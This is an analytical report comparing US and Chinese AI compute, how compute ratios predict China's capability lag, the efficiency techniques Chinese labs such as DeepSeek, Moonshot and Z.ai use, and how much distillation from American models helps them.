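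The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the 2024 US and Chinese shares of compute, 75% and 15%, to stay about the same through 2027. China's slower growth makes that look doubtful. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an IDC projection that compute inside China will grow from 1,037 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028. That is a 2.7x increase, about as much as the world's stock now grows in one year. The projection leaves out compute rented abroad, but the November 2026 rule makes those rentals harder to count on.

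### The ratio between developers

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. All of China had about 2 million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

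Epoch AI has not yet published comparable figures for individual Chinese developers, so spending has to serve as a guide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, so OpenAI outspent the two Chinese companies by roughly 25 to 1.

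The big Chinese companies have more compute than these start-ups, but they also describe a large gap. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports a warning from Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, that American labs have 10 to 100 times more compute. A reasonable range for 2025 is 10 to 50 times, depending on which developers one compares.

The ratio of US to Chinese developers' compute will probably grow. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. At 12 gigawatts and the Blackwell rate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, it would have about 14 million, or about twice what the forecasts give all of China. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows Anthropic's compute spending growing faster than OpenAI's, at 4x a year against 3x. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue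 of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can't easily pay for similar growth even if they can get the chips. If the ratio doubles, as OpenAI's plans suggest, it will be between 20 and 100 by 2028.

### The ratio between training runs

The largest US training run of 2025 used 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese run, but the ratio depends heavily on the models compared. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only 4.4 times its estimate for Qwen3-Max. Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the GPT-5 estimate.

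Huawei's Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 in early 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin should then have about 32 times that number, and the New Mexico site should have 36 times that number by the end of the year. But a Chinese company could build a larger cluster if the government sent it enough chips. A third of China's 2028 chip output would make a cluster of 0.5 to 1 million H100-equivalents, which is a tenth to a fifth the size of the New Mexico site.

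| US compute divided by Chinese compute | Latest estimate | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | 6–8 (late 2026) | 10–25 |
| Leading developers | 10–50 (2025) | 20–100 |
| Largest training runs | 4–33 (2025) | 5–35 |

The national ratio is the lowest because it includes a lot of compute that isn't used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to rank videos, choose advertisements or run smaller models. The same is true in China, where large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba hold many of the chips. Several of the best Chinese models come from start-ups that have far fewer chips, which is why the ratio between developers is higher.

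The formula strictly calls for the ratio between training runs. But a country with few chips can keep that ratio low by concentrating them on one model, so it is the least useful of the three ratios for judging long-run capacity.

### Does the formula fit the observed lag?

The national compute ratio of 6 to 8 gives a lag of 8 to 9 months at g = 15, close to the observed average of seven. A seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 5. Because g is an assumption, the agreement may be partly luck.

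The developer ratio predicts a lag of 10 to 17 months, which is too long. The ratio between training runs fits even worse in most cases. The predicted lags below use the compute ratio between two models released at about the same time, with g = 15. The observed lag is the age of the latest US leader that the Chinese model had matched on the ECI.

| US model | Chinese model | Ratio | Predicted lag (months) | Observed lag (months) |
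|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Dec 2024 | DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Grok 4, Jul 2025 | Qwen3, reasoning version, Jul 2025 | 104 | 21 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Qwen3-Max, Sep 2025 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | 16 | 12 | 7 |

The formula fails most clearly for Grok. xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for that Qwen3 model, but Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the ECI. Grok 3, from February 2025, took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored no higher than DeepSeek R1, which took 4 × 10^24. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and 4 were inefficient for their size. If so, the formula's assumption that both sides have equally good methods doesn't hold here, and the ratio reflects xAI's inefficiency more than the gap between the two countries.

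o1 gives a cleaner test. Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3 passed it after seven months. If methods improve 3x a year, a lab should need about 1.9 times less compute to match a seven-month-old model. Alibaba used about 8 times less, going by Epoch AI's guess of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1. Chinese labs therefore got about four times more out of their compute than the formula allows, unless the guess for o1 is badly off. Anthropic, which has lobbied for tighter controls, attributes the closeness of Chinese labs to talent, loopholes in the export rules and distillation.

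Release dates make the mismatch slightly worse. A Chinese model can match an American one only once it is released, so the measured lag includes some waiting time that the formula ignores. The true lag in ability to build models is, if anything, shorter than the measured lag.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show that improvements do not always come from extra compute in the final training run. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was an attempt at another large jump in size. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team was aiming for another 10x and had to train across several clusters because no single one was large enough. If the 10x is counted from GPT-4, whose run took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26, or about 60 times DeepSeek V3's 3.4 × 10^24.

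GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI judges that it very likely used less training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third as much as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Pre-training, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to be useful. Since late 2024, post-training has included large amounts of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind o1 and R1. Before that, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

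Epoch AI illustrates the change with rough costs. Under the old approach, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, which cuts the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

A developer that kept the large pre-training budget and added the new methods should have got an even better model. But reinforcement learning was hard to scale quickly, because it needed good training problems and experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, so it scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

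For about a year, American labs had more compute than they knew how to use well in a single run, while Chinese labs had enough to reach the efficient size. This is probably a large part of why R1 came so close to o1 with about a tenth of the compute, and it fits Amodei's description of a temporary crossover point.

That period should be ending. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, the two are equal in eight months. Tripling post-training then doubles the total compute for the run, and later triplings nearly triple it. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought this growth could not last much more than a year, and expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5. A lab with ten times the compute would then again be able to scale ten times as far.

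Epoch AI also considers the possibility that a shortage of good training text and practice problems will limit progress more than compute does. If so, a larger cluster would help less, at least until labs found a way to make more of both, and the lag might stay shorter than the formula predicts. But labs can use models to write training material, which takes compute, so this bottleneck may also favour the side with more compute.

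### Experiments and users

The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends on research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and its final run for GPT-4.5 cost between $200 million and $500 million, or 4 to 10% of that. Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI compiled. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run for its flagship model shrank. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

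Experiments improve methods, so a developer with more compute should gain algorithmic efficiency faster. The formula leaves this out because it gives both sides the same efficiency. That would be roughly right if every discovery spread at once, but labs keep some discoveries to themselves. The better they keep secrets, the less accurate the assumption is and the more the ratio of research compute matters.

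American developers also have far more users. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve around a billion of them. A Chinese start-up that publishes its model's parameters leaves much of the serving to whoever downloads the model, so it can put a larger share of its chips into research. The US-to-China ratio of research compute is then smaller than the ratio of total compute.

Duplication shrinks the American advantage further. When five US labs each test the same idea, they use five times as much compute as one lab would but don't learn five times as much. Chinese labs also duplicate one another's work, though they avoid some of this by publishing their methods and parameters. So there are decent reasons to think the national ratio, or even a lower one, might predict the lag better than the much larger ratio between developers.

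### What a growing ratio would do

Epoch AI suggests that the lag has been steady because the ratio of US to Chinese total compute has been fairly steady too. It offers this as a weak guess, since nobody has good data on total compute budgets over time. It expects the American construction boom and China's chip shortage to increase the ratio in the near term. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu AI, has said that the capability gap may already be widening.

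If the national ratio of US to Chinese compute rises from about 7 now to between 10 and 25 at the end of 2028, and effective compute keeps growing 15x a year, China's lag would grow by about 2 to 6 months, from seven months now to roughly 9 to 13. The upper end would barely count as a wide gap.

Slower compute growth would lengthen the lag as much as the rising ratio would. If growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, the present lag would stretch to about 9 months even if the ratio stayed the same. With the rising ratio as well, the lag would be 12 to 17 months. The top of that range is unlikely, since a slowdown in American construction would also hold the ratio down, but even the bottom meets the one-year threshold.

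These figures assume that Chinese labs keep getting several times more from their compute than the formula predicts. They also describe the compute available at the end of 2028, and it takes about five months to go from a completed cluster to a released model. Much of any widening of the gap would therefore appear only in models released in 2029.

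## Can better algorithms stand in for missing chips?

Chinese labs have found many ways to get more work out of each chip, mostly by redesigning their models to need less arithmetic and memory for each word. These savings help explain how the labs stay within months of the frontier with a fraction of the compute. They do less to close the gap, because the labs publish most of their methods and American labs can use them on more chips.

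### Using a few parameters at a time

An ordinary language model uses all of its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek V3, which R1 is built on, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token.

This shrinks the training run, whose size is roughly

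FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Each active parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training works back through the model to correct it. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts V3's training text at about 22 tokens per parameter, or 14.8 trillion tokens in all, so the run took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

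If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for each token, it would have needed 18 times as much computation. The real saving is smaller, because an ordinary model of that size would probably also have been more capable than V3.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs them. Even at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of 18 H100s. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips. Saving arithmetic but not memory is an awkward trade-off for China, which has a worse shortage of memory chips than of logic chips.

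The experts are also on different chips, so the chips spend time passing tokens between them. DeepSeek reduced this delay by dividing the experts into small groups and moving the data for one group while the chips do the computation for another. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, DeepSeek claims speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for running models in general, and up to 1.96 times in cases such as reinforcement learning. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

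### Remembering less of the text

A model chooses each new token based on the text so far, using a step called attention. To avoid reprocessing the whole text each time, the model uses a KV cache, which stores results already computed for every earlier token. The cache grows with the text and takes up a chip's high-bandwidth memory.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced in 2024 with its V2 model, replaces the full cache with a compressed version. DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 80% smaller than that of its previous large model.

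Compression makes the notes smaller, but the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the total work. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, from 2025, adds a lightweight scorer that picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model attends only to those. Z.ai adopted the method for GLM-5 and reported that it cut attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 with no loss of quality.

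DeepSeek's V4 models also merge the notes. V4 Pro alternates between two kinds of layer. One merges the notes on every 4 tokens into one entry, then attends to the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges the notes on every 128 tokens and attends to every entry. For a million-token text, the first kind stores 250,000 entries and the second about 7,800, an average of about 129,000 per layer, compared with a million without merging. Both kinds also keep full notes on the latest 128 tokens, since recent tokens usually matter most.

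DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro's cache for a million tokens is 10% the size of V3.2's, partly because V4 Pro stores most of the cache at lower precision. At that length, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, although it has more active parameters (49 billion against 37 billion). The savings are smaller on short texts, but long texts matter more than they used to because an AI agent that works for hours on a programming job has to keep track of everything it has done.

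### Fewer bits and better updates

Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and the numbers take half the space. Training in 8 bits is harder because rounding errors build up, but DeepSeek did this successfully for much of V3's training. V4 and K3 use only 4 bits for the parameters in their experts. This halves the memory those parameters need compared with 8 bits, but DeepSeek points out that today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. It thinks future chips could multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers about a third more efficiently.

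Labs can also save compute by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a whole block of parameters as one matrix and evens out the change so that a few patterns don't dominate. Moonshot researchers reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same quality.

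Training very large models with Muon can become unstable because the scores used in attention can grow without limit. To train Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model of July 2025, Moonshot added a step that scales the scores down when they get too big. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 and avoided the problem by normalising the inputs to those scores. Muon also has to process each matrix whole, which makes it harder to split a model across thousands of chips. DeepSeek's solution to this typically needs less than 10% extra memory.

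### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4

Kimi K3 uses a method called Kimi Delta Attention to replace most of the growing cache with a fixed-size running summary. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers work this way, and the other 24 use a form of DeepSeek's latent attention that can still look up any earlier token.

K3 also changes how information moves between layers. Each layer of a normal model receives the sum of everything the earlier layers produced. K3's layers can instead draw selectively on earlier layers.

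Moonshot claims, based on its own measurement, that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute. The figure combines the effects of the new attention mechanism, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes, so it can't be credited to any one method.

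Z.ai took a different route with its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4. It started from the trained GLM-5 and ran 28 of the layers twice, with the second pass refining the results of the first. In the company's test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this gave a noticeable improvement for about 10% more total training compute, according to the Russian news report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026).

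This design saves memory but not arithmetic, since the repeated layers take extra computation every time the model runs. That suits a country short of high-bandwidth memory. If GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters, as Z.ai claims, it does so with a quarter to three eighths of the memory for parameters. But when Z.ai made the claim in November, it had published neither full benchmark results nor the model's parameters, and nobody outside the company had tested it. Z.ai admits that the model tends to get stuck in long rounds of reasoning and self-checking, which use up some of the computing a smaller model is meant to save.

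### The DeepSeek V3 training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in late 2024. Its technical report gives the total as 2.788 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and assumes a rental price of $2 for each:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

2.788 million ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,360 hours, or 57 days

Dividing the run's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by those GPU-hours gives about 330 trillion operations a second per chip. That is a sixth of the H800's peak speed for 8-bit numbers and a third of its peak for 16-bit numbers, which is fairly ordinary utilization. DeepSeek's low cost seems to have come mainly from a model that needed little arithmetic, and much less from unusually high chip utilization.

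The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. It excludes research, staff and hardware, as well as the later training that turned V3 into R1. Grogan makes the common mistake of giving "under $6 million" as the cost of R1.

OpenAI's spending allows a rough guess at the cost of the missing research. GPT-4.5's final training run cost 4 to 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If V3's final run was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending on research compute, the total would have been $56 million to $140 million. DeepSeek's reported stock of about 50,000 Nvidia chips (H800s, H100s and H20s) would imply even more computing. Running all year, those chips could supply about 440 million GPU-hours, and V3's final run used 0.6% of that amount.

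V3's successors have used more compute. The table applies the same formula to several of them. It covers only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
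| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Apr 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2 × 10^25 |

The GLM figures come from Z.ai's model page *GLM 5*, and K3's active parameter count comes from *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report that followed the launch. The K3 estimate assumes that Moonshot trained on as much text as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

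V4 Pro took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3, and K3 took perhaps six times as much. At V3's speed per chip, K3 would have needed about 17 million GPU-hours, or nearly a year on V3's 2,048 chips. Moonshot must have used a much larger cluster or much faster chips, so V3's $5.6 million run is a poor guide to what a leading Chinese model needs now. K3's run would still be only about a third the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

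### What a published method does to the lag

If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, both countries reach each level of capability sooner, but the ratio between American and Chinese effective compute stays the same, and so does the lag. Because American labs have more compute, they can also use the method to build something that no Chinese lab has enough compute to build, which is the "performance effect" that Heim and Huang described.

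A method that only Chinese labs had would be different. If it doubled their effective compute while American effective compute was growing 15 times a year, the lag would shrink by

ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months.

Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain would be worth about four months if American labs had none of it. But Moonshot published its technical report on 27 July, eleven days after launching K3, and released the model's parameters at about the same time.

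Publishing a new design doesn't immediately end the advantage it gives, because other labs usually need a new training run to adopt it, and the resulting model may take about five months to reach the public. A Chinese lab that keeps inventing could therefore keep a small edge even if it publishes everything it invents. American labs can keep a larger edge from their own inventions because they publish much less. They may well have already found some of the Chinese methods without disclosing them.

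The methods do spread between labs. Z.ai uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and DeepSeek uses Muon, which Moonshot had shown could work at scale. DeepSeek credits OpenAI with two of the techniques in V4, one of which helped keep training stable. Labs that rarely cooperate have ended up with similar designs. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* compares seven models from 2026, including K3, and finds that typically about a quarter of a model's layers can look up any earlier part of the text.

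Some methods are worth more to a lab with weaker hardware, even after publication. DeepSeek calculates that a chip needs one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second, if chips communicate and compute at the same time, as they do when running V4. A Blackwell chip would need about 0.8 terabytes a second, less than half of what the links in Nvidia's racks provide. Reducing the link speed a chip needs therefore matters little to a lab with Blackwell racks, but it could matter a lot on Huawei's large systems, where data slows down between distant chips. Methods that shrink the KV cache could also help labs with weaker hardware more, although American companies are short of memory too.

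Export controls seem to have pushed Chinese research toward efficiency. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on areas such as compressing models and running them cheaply. But much of that work helps people adapt and run existing models, and does little to reduce the cost of training a new frontier model. The paper also found that American researchers engage with Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do, so they would probably notice a useful Chinese method.

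American labs might still neglect efficiency because they have the resources to do so. Grogan argues that nobody involved has much reason to use fewer chips, because cloud companies invest in AI labs and get the money back when the labs rent their chips. This may explain some waste, such as the inefficiency that Epoch AI suspects in Grok 3 and 4. But it doesn't fit OpenAI well, which was short of compute for its users and replaced GPT-4.5 with a better model from a smaller training run.

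### Are large training runs still needed?

Grogan argues that large-scale pre-training no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage. He estimates that training costs rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2 to about $500 million for GPT-4.5, while each generation improved by less than the one before. GPT-4 cost more than ten times as much to train as GPT-3, and raised the score on a broad knowledge test from about 70% to 86.4%. He thinks that capability now comes from further training after pre-training, letting models reason for longer, and combining them with tools.

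The test scores are weak evidence of diminishing returns. GPT-4 raised the score from 70% to 86.4%, making fewer than half as many mistakes as GPT-3, and a starting score of 70% left no room for a gain as large as the earlier ones. Grogan's comparison of DeepSeek's costs with the $5 billion to $10 billion that Amodei had projected for training runs in 2025 and 2026 is also misleading. It compares the cost of renting chips for one final run with forecasts for a later generation of models, and R1 matched o1, which did not cost billions.

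GPT-5 shows that a smaller training run can produce a better model when a new method comes along. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also need many chips, so a Chinese lab that gave up on large pre-training runs would still be short of compute.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* argues that capability comes from a model's "access structure" (how its layers reach back into the text), not its scale. K3 is an odd example for this claim, because it has almost the same share of lookup layers as an earlier 48-billion-parameter Moonshot model but 58 times as many parameters. If scale didn't matter, Moonshot would have had little reason to build the larger model.

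Chinese labs behave as if scale still matters. On the GLM-5 page, Z.ai calls scaling "still one of the most important ways" to improve a model. Moonshot AI says its models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3's launch, but acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies used their efficiency gains to build bigger models rather than to train models of the same quality on fewer chips.

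Alibaba and Tencent have also warned of chip shortages, and Moonshot's plans for Kimi K4 depend on compute it rents abroad. genaiassembling notes in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute. The shortage is also visible, on a small scale, in the footnotes to Moonshot's benchmark results. Moonshot ran two tests on H20s and had to adjust the speed targets in one of them to suit the slower hardware.

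K3's price supports the same conclusion. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with R1, which had been a cheap substitute for American models. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and the output price is nearly seven times what DeepSeek charged for R1. Repeated input costs only $0.30 per million tokens, a discount that the new attention method helps make possible. Moonshot says over 90% of input in coding work is repeated, which would lower the average input price for that work to about $0.57 or less. Even with this discount, K3, the model that came closest to the American frontier in 2026, was big and expensive.

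### Who is improving faster?

American and Chinese gains in algorithmic efficiency can't yet be compared directly, because the leading American labs disclose too little. The Chinese figures don't look exceptional. K3 came out a year after K2, so Moonshot's claimed gain is about 2.5 times a year, slightly below the threefold annual gain often assumed for the whole field.

DeepSeek's own tests allow a second, rougher check. Before any further training, V4 Flash beat V3.2, a model with V3's dimensions, on 17 of 24 tests. By the formula, V4 Flash took about three quarters of the pre-training compute that V3 took sixteen months earlier. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year, a model of equal quality should have needed less than a quarter of V3's compute. Because V4 Flash was better than V3.2, the true gain was larger than this suggests, but it is hard to tell by how much.

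American models may also need fewer parameters. scaling01 infers from a remark by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has roughly 1.5 trillion, about half as many as K3. If that is right, Moonshot reached roughly the level of Opus 4.8 with a considerably larger model. Total parameters are an unreliable measure of compute, though, since the number active for each token could be quite different. K3 also uses its reasoning less efficiently than American models do.

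By scaling01's estimate, the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, even after correcting for the index's upper limit. Epoch AI's index shows little difference in speed over a longer period. But even equal speed is surprising if American training runs have grown faster. From V3 to V4 Pro and K3, the compute used in the largest of these Chinese runs grew about two- to threefold a year. To match American effective compute growing 15-fold a year, Chinese labs would have needed roughly five- to sevenfold gains a year from everything except compute.

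That calculation probably overstates Chinese labs' progress in algorithms. OpenAI shrank its largest run between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so American effective compute may have grown by much less than 15 times a year over this period. The five-to-sevenfold figure would also include much more than better algorithms. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than going first, that Chinese labs train for the public tests that make up the index, and that they learn from the outputs of American models. The analysis also covered only the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which may have been lucky. The simplest reading is that algorithms improve at about the same rate in both countries, and that most of any extra Chinese speed comes from following American labs.

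## How much do Chinese labs gain by following and by distilling US models?

Chinese labs would probably trail by one to five months more than they do now if they could not train on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. This is a rough inference, because nobody has measured the effect directly and informed people disagree sharply. In September 2026 three US security agencies described distillation as the core of Chinese AI companies' strategy, but Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open American models, doubts it is a crucial factor.

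A follower has advantages besides distillation. It knows which results are possible, can read what the leader publishes, and can hire people who have done the work before.

### Knowing that it can be done

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and said little about how it trained the model, but it had shown that a model gets much better at mathematics and coding when it learns to reason at length. R1's training required generating millions of practice solutions, which is a risky use of scarce chips when the method might not work. The success of o1 removed much of that risk.

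Epoch AI compares following another lab to running a four-minute mile after someone else has done it. Once one lab has done something, the others know they can do it too and put serious effort into it. Several labs followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

The four months between o1-preview and R1 probably make DeepSeek look faster than it was. DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1, in early 2024, so it was already working on reinforcement learning for reasoning before o1-preview appeared. How much o1 sped up R1's release is unclear.

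A lab that waits for an American release before it starts work is unlikely to get much closer than about four months behind. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new model's methods on release day would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Testing brings the total to about four months, which is also the shortest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

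### Reading and hiring

Followers can sometimes reproduce a result from partial information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a lab that reads about a method still has to test what works on its own models, and those experiments require chips. American labs also read Chinese papers, which offsets part of the Chinese labs' gain.

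Hiring from American labs seems to help less. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Chinese labs can recruit at home instead. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece by students, argues that Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities now produce engineers as good as those from Stanford and MIT. Its evidence is mostly conversations with researchers. If it is right, Chinese labs would have this talent even if they were in the lead, so it is not an advantage of following.

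### Four ways to learn from a stronger model

People use "distillation" for several techniques that transfer different things. In the original version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The student's training minimises

loss = −Σ P(w) log Q(w),

where P(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, Q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 92% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney". The student then learns from one example both the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

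This copies a model efficiently, but it needs the teacher's full probabilities, which American companies do not give their customers. Lambert therefore argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that a Chinese lab cannot distil Claude or GPT in this strict sense. Labs can distil their own models or open-weight ones this way.

Chinese labs can train their own models on a closed model's written answers. The student model sees only the tokens the teacher chose, not their probabilities. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 92% probability and "Sydney" 6%, the student would see "Canberra" in about 92 of 100 samples and "Sydney" in about six. With enough samples, this trains the student in the same direction as the full probabilities would, but it takes much more text. Written answers teach format, tone and routine tasks well. They are less useful on hard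 problems, because a student that cannot solve an olympiad question learns little from seeing only the final answer.

Training on reasoning traces, the long working a model produces before its answer, solves part of that problem. Public training sets have grown with this change. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Tokens per prompt rose from about 190 to more than 8,000, so longer responses account for more of the growth than extra prompts do. Traces show the student model which steps to try and when to go back, though it can also copy the look of careful reasoning without reasoning much better.

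A stronger model can also grade a student model's work or set its exercises for reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a maths answer but not the quality of a business report, so a lab can ask a stronger model to score the report against a list of criteria. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way. Grading transfers the stronger model's standards rather than its skill, so the student still has to find its own solutions using its own lab's chips.

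### What survives the transfer

Some of the clearest public numbers come from early 2025, when DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own R1 model. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, so this is close to the best case for this kind of distillation. The figures, compiled by Epoch AI, are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
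|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Models distilled from R1 retain its performance very well on MATH, a set of competition problems on which R1 scores close to the maximum, but not on the harder AIME problems or the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. The smallest student scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. The largest student keeps most of R1's ability, but it uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, so it needs nearly as much arithmetic per token.

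Distilling takes very little data compared with training a model. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives about 622 GPU-hours for distilling an 8-billion-parameter model and an estimated 1.2 million for training one from scratch. That ratio of about 1,900 is a misleading measure of what a follower saves, because the distillation run almost certainly starts from a model that someone has already pre-trained, and the figure leaves out the compute used to build the teacher.

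Distillation saves much less across a broad range of skills. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with one-sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit for distillation because other improvements also contributed.

A distilled model can do almost as well as its teacher in user votes even when it is clearly weaker at harder work. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the distilled GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though OpenAI's mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. The best American model would have won the same share of votes against the best Chinese one on Arena in March 2026.

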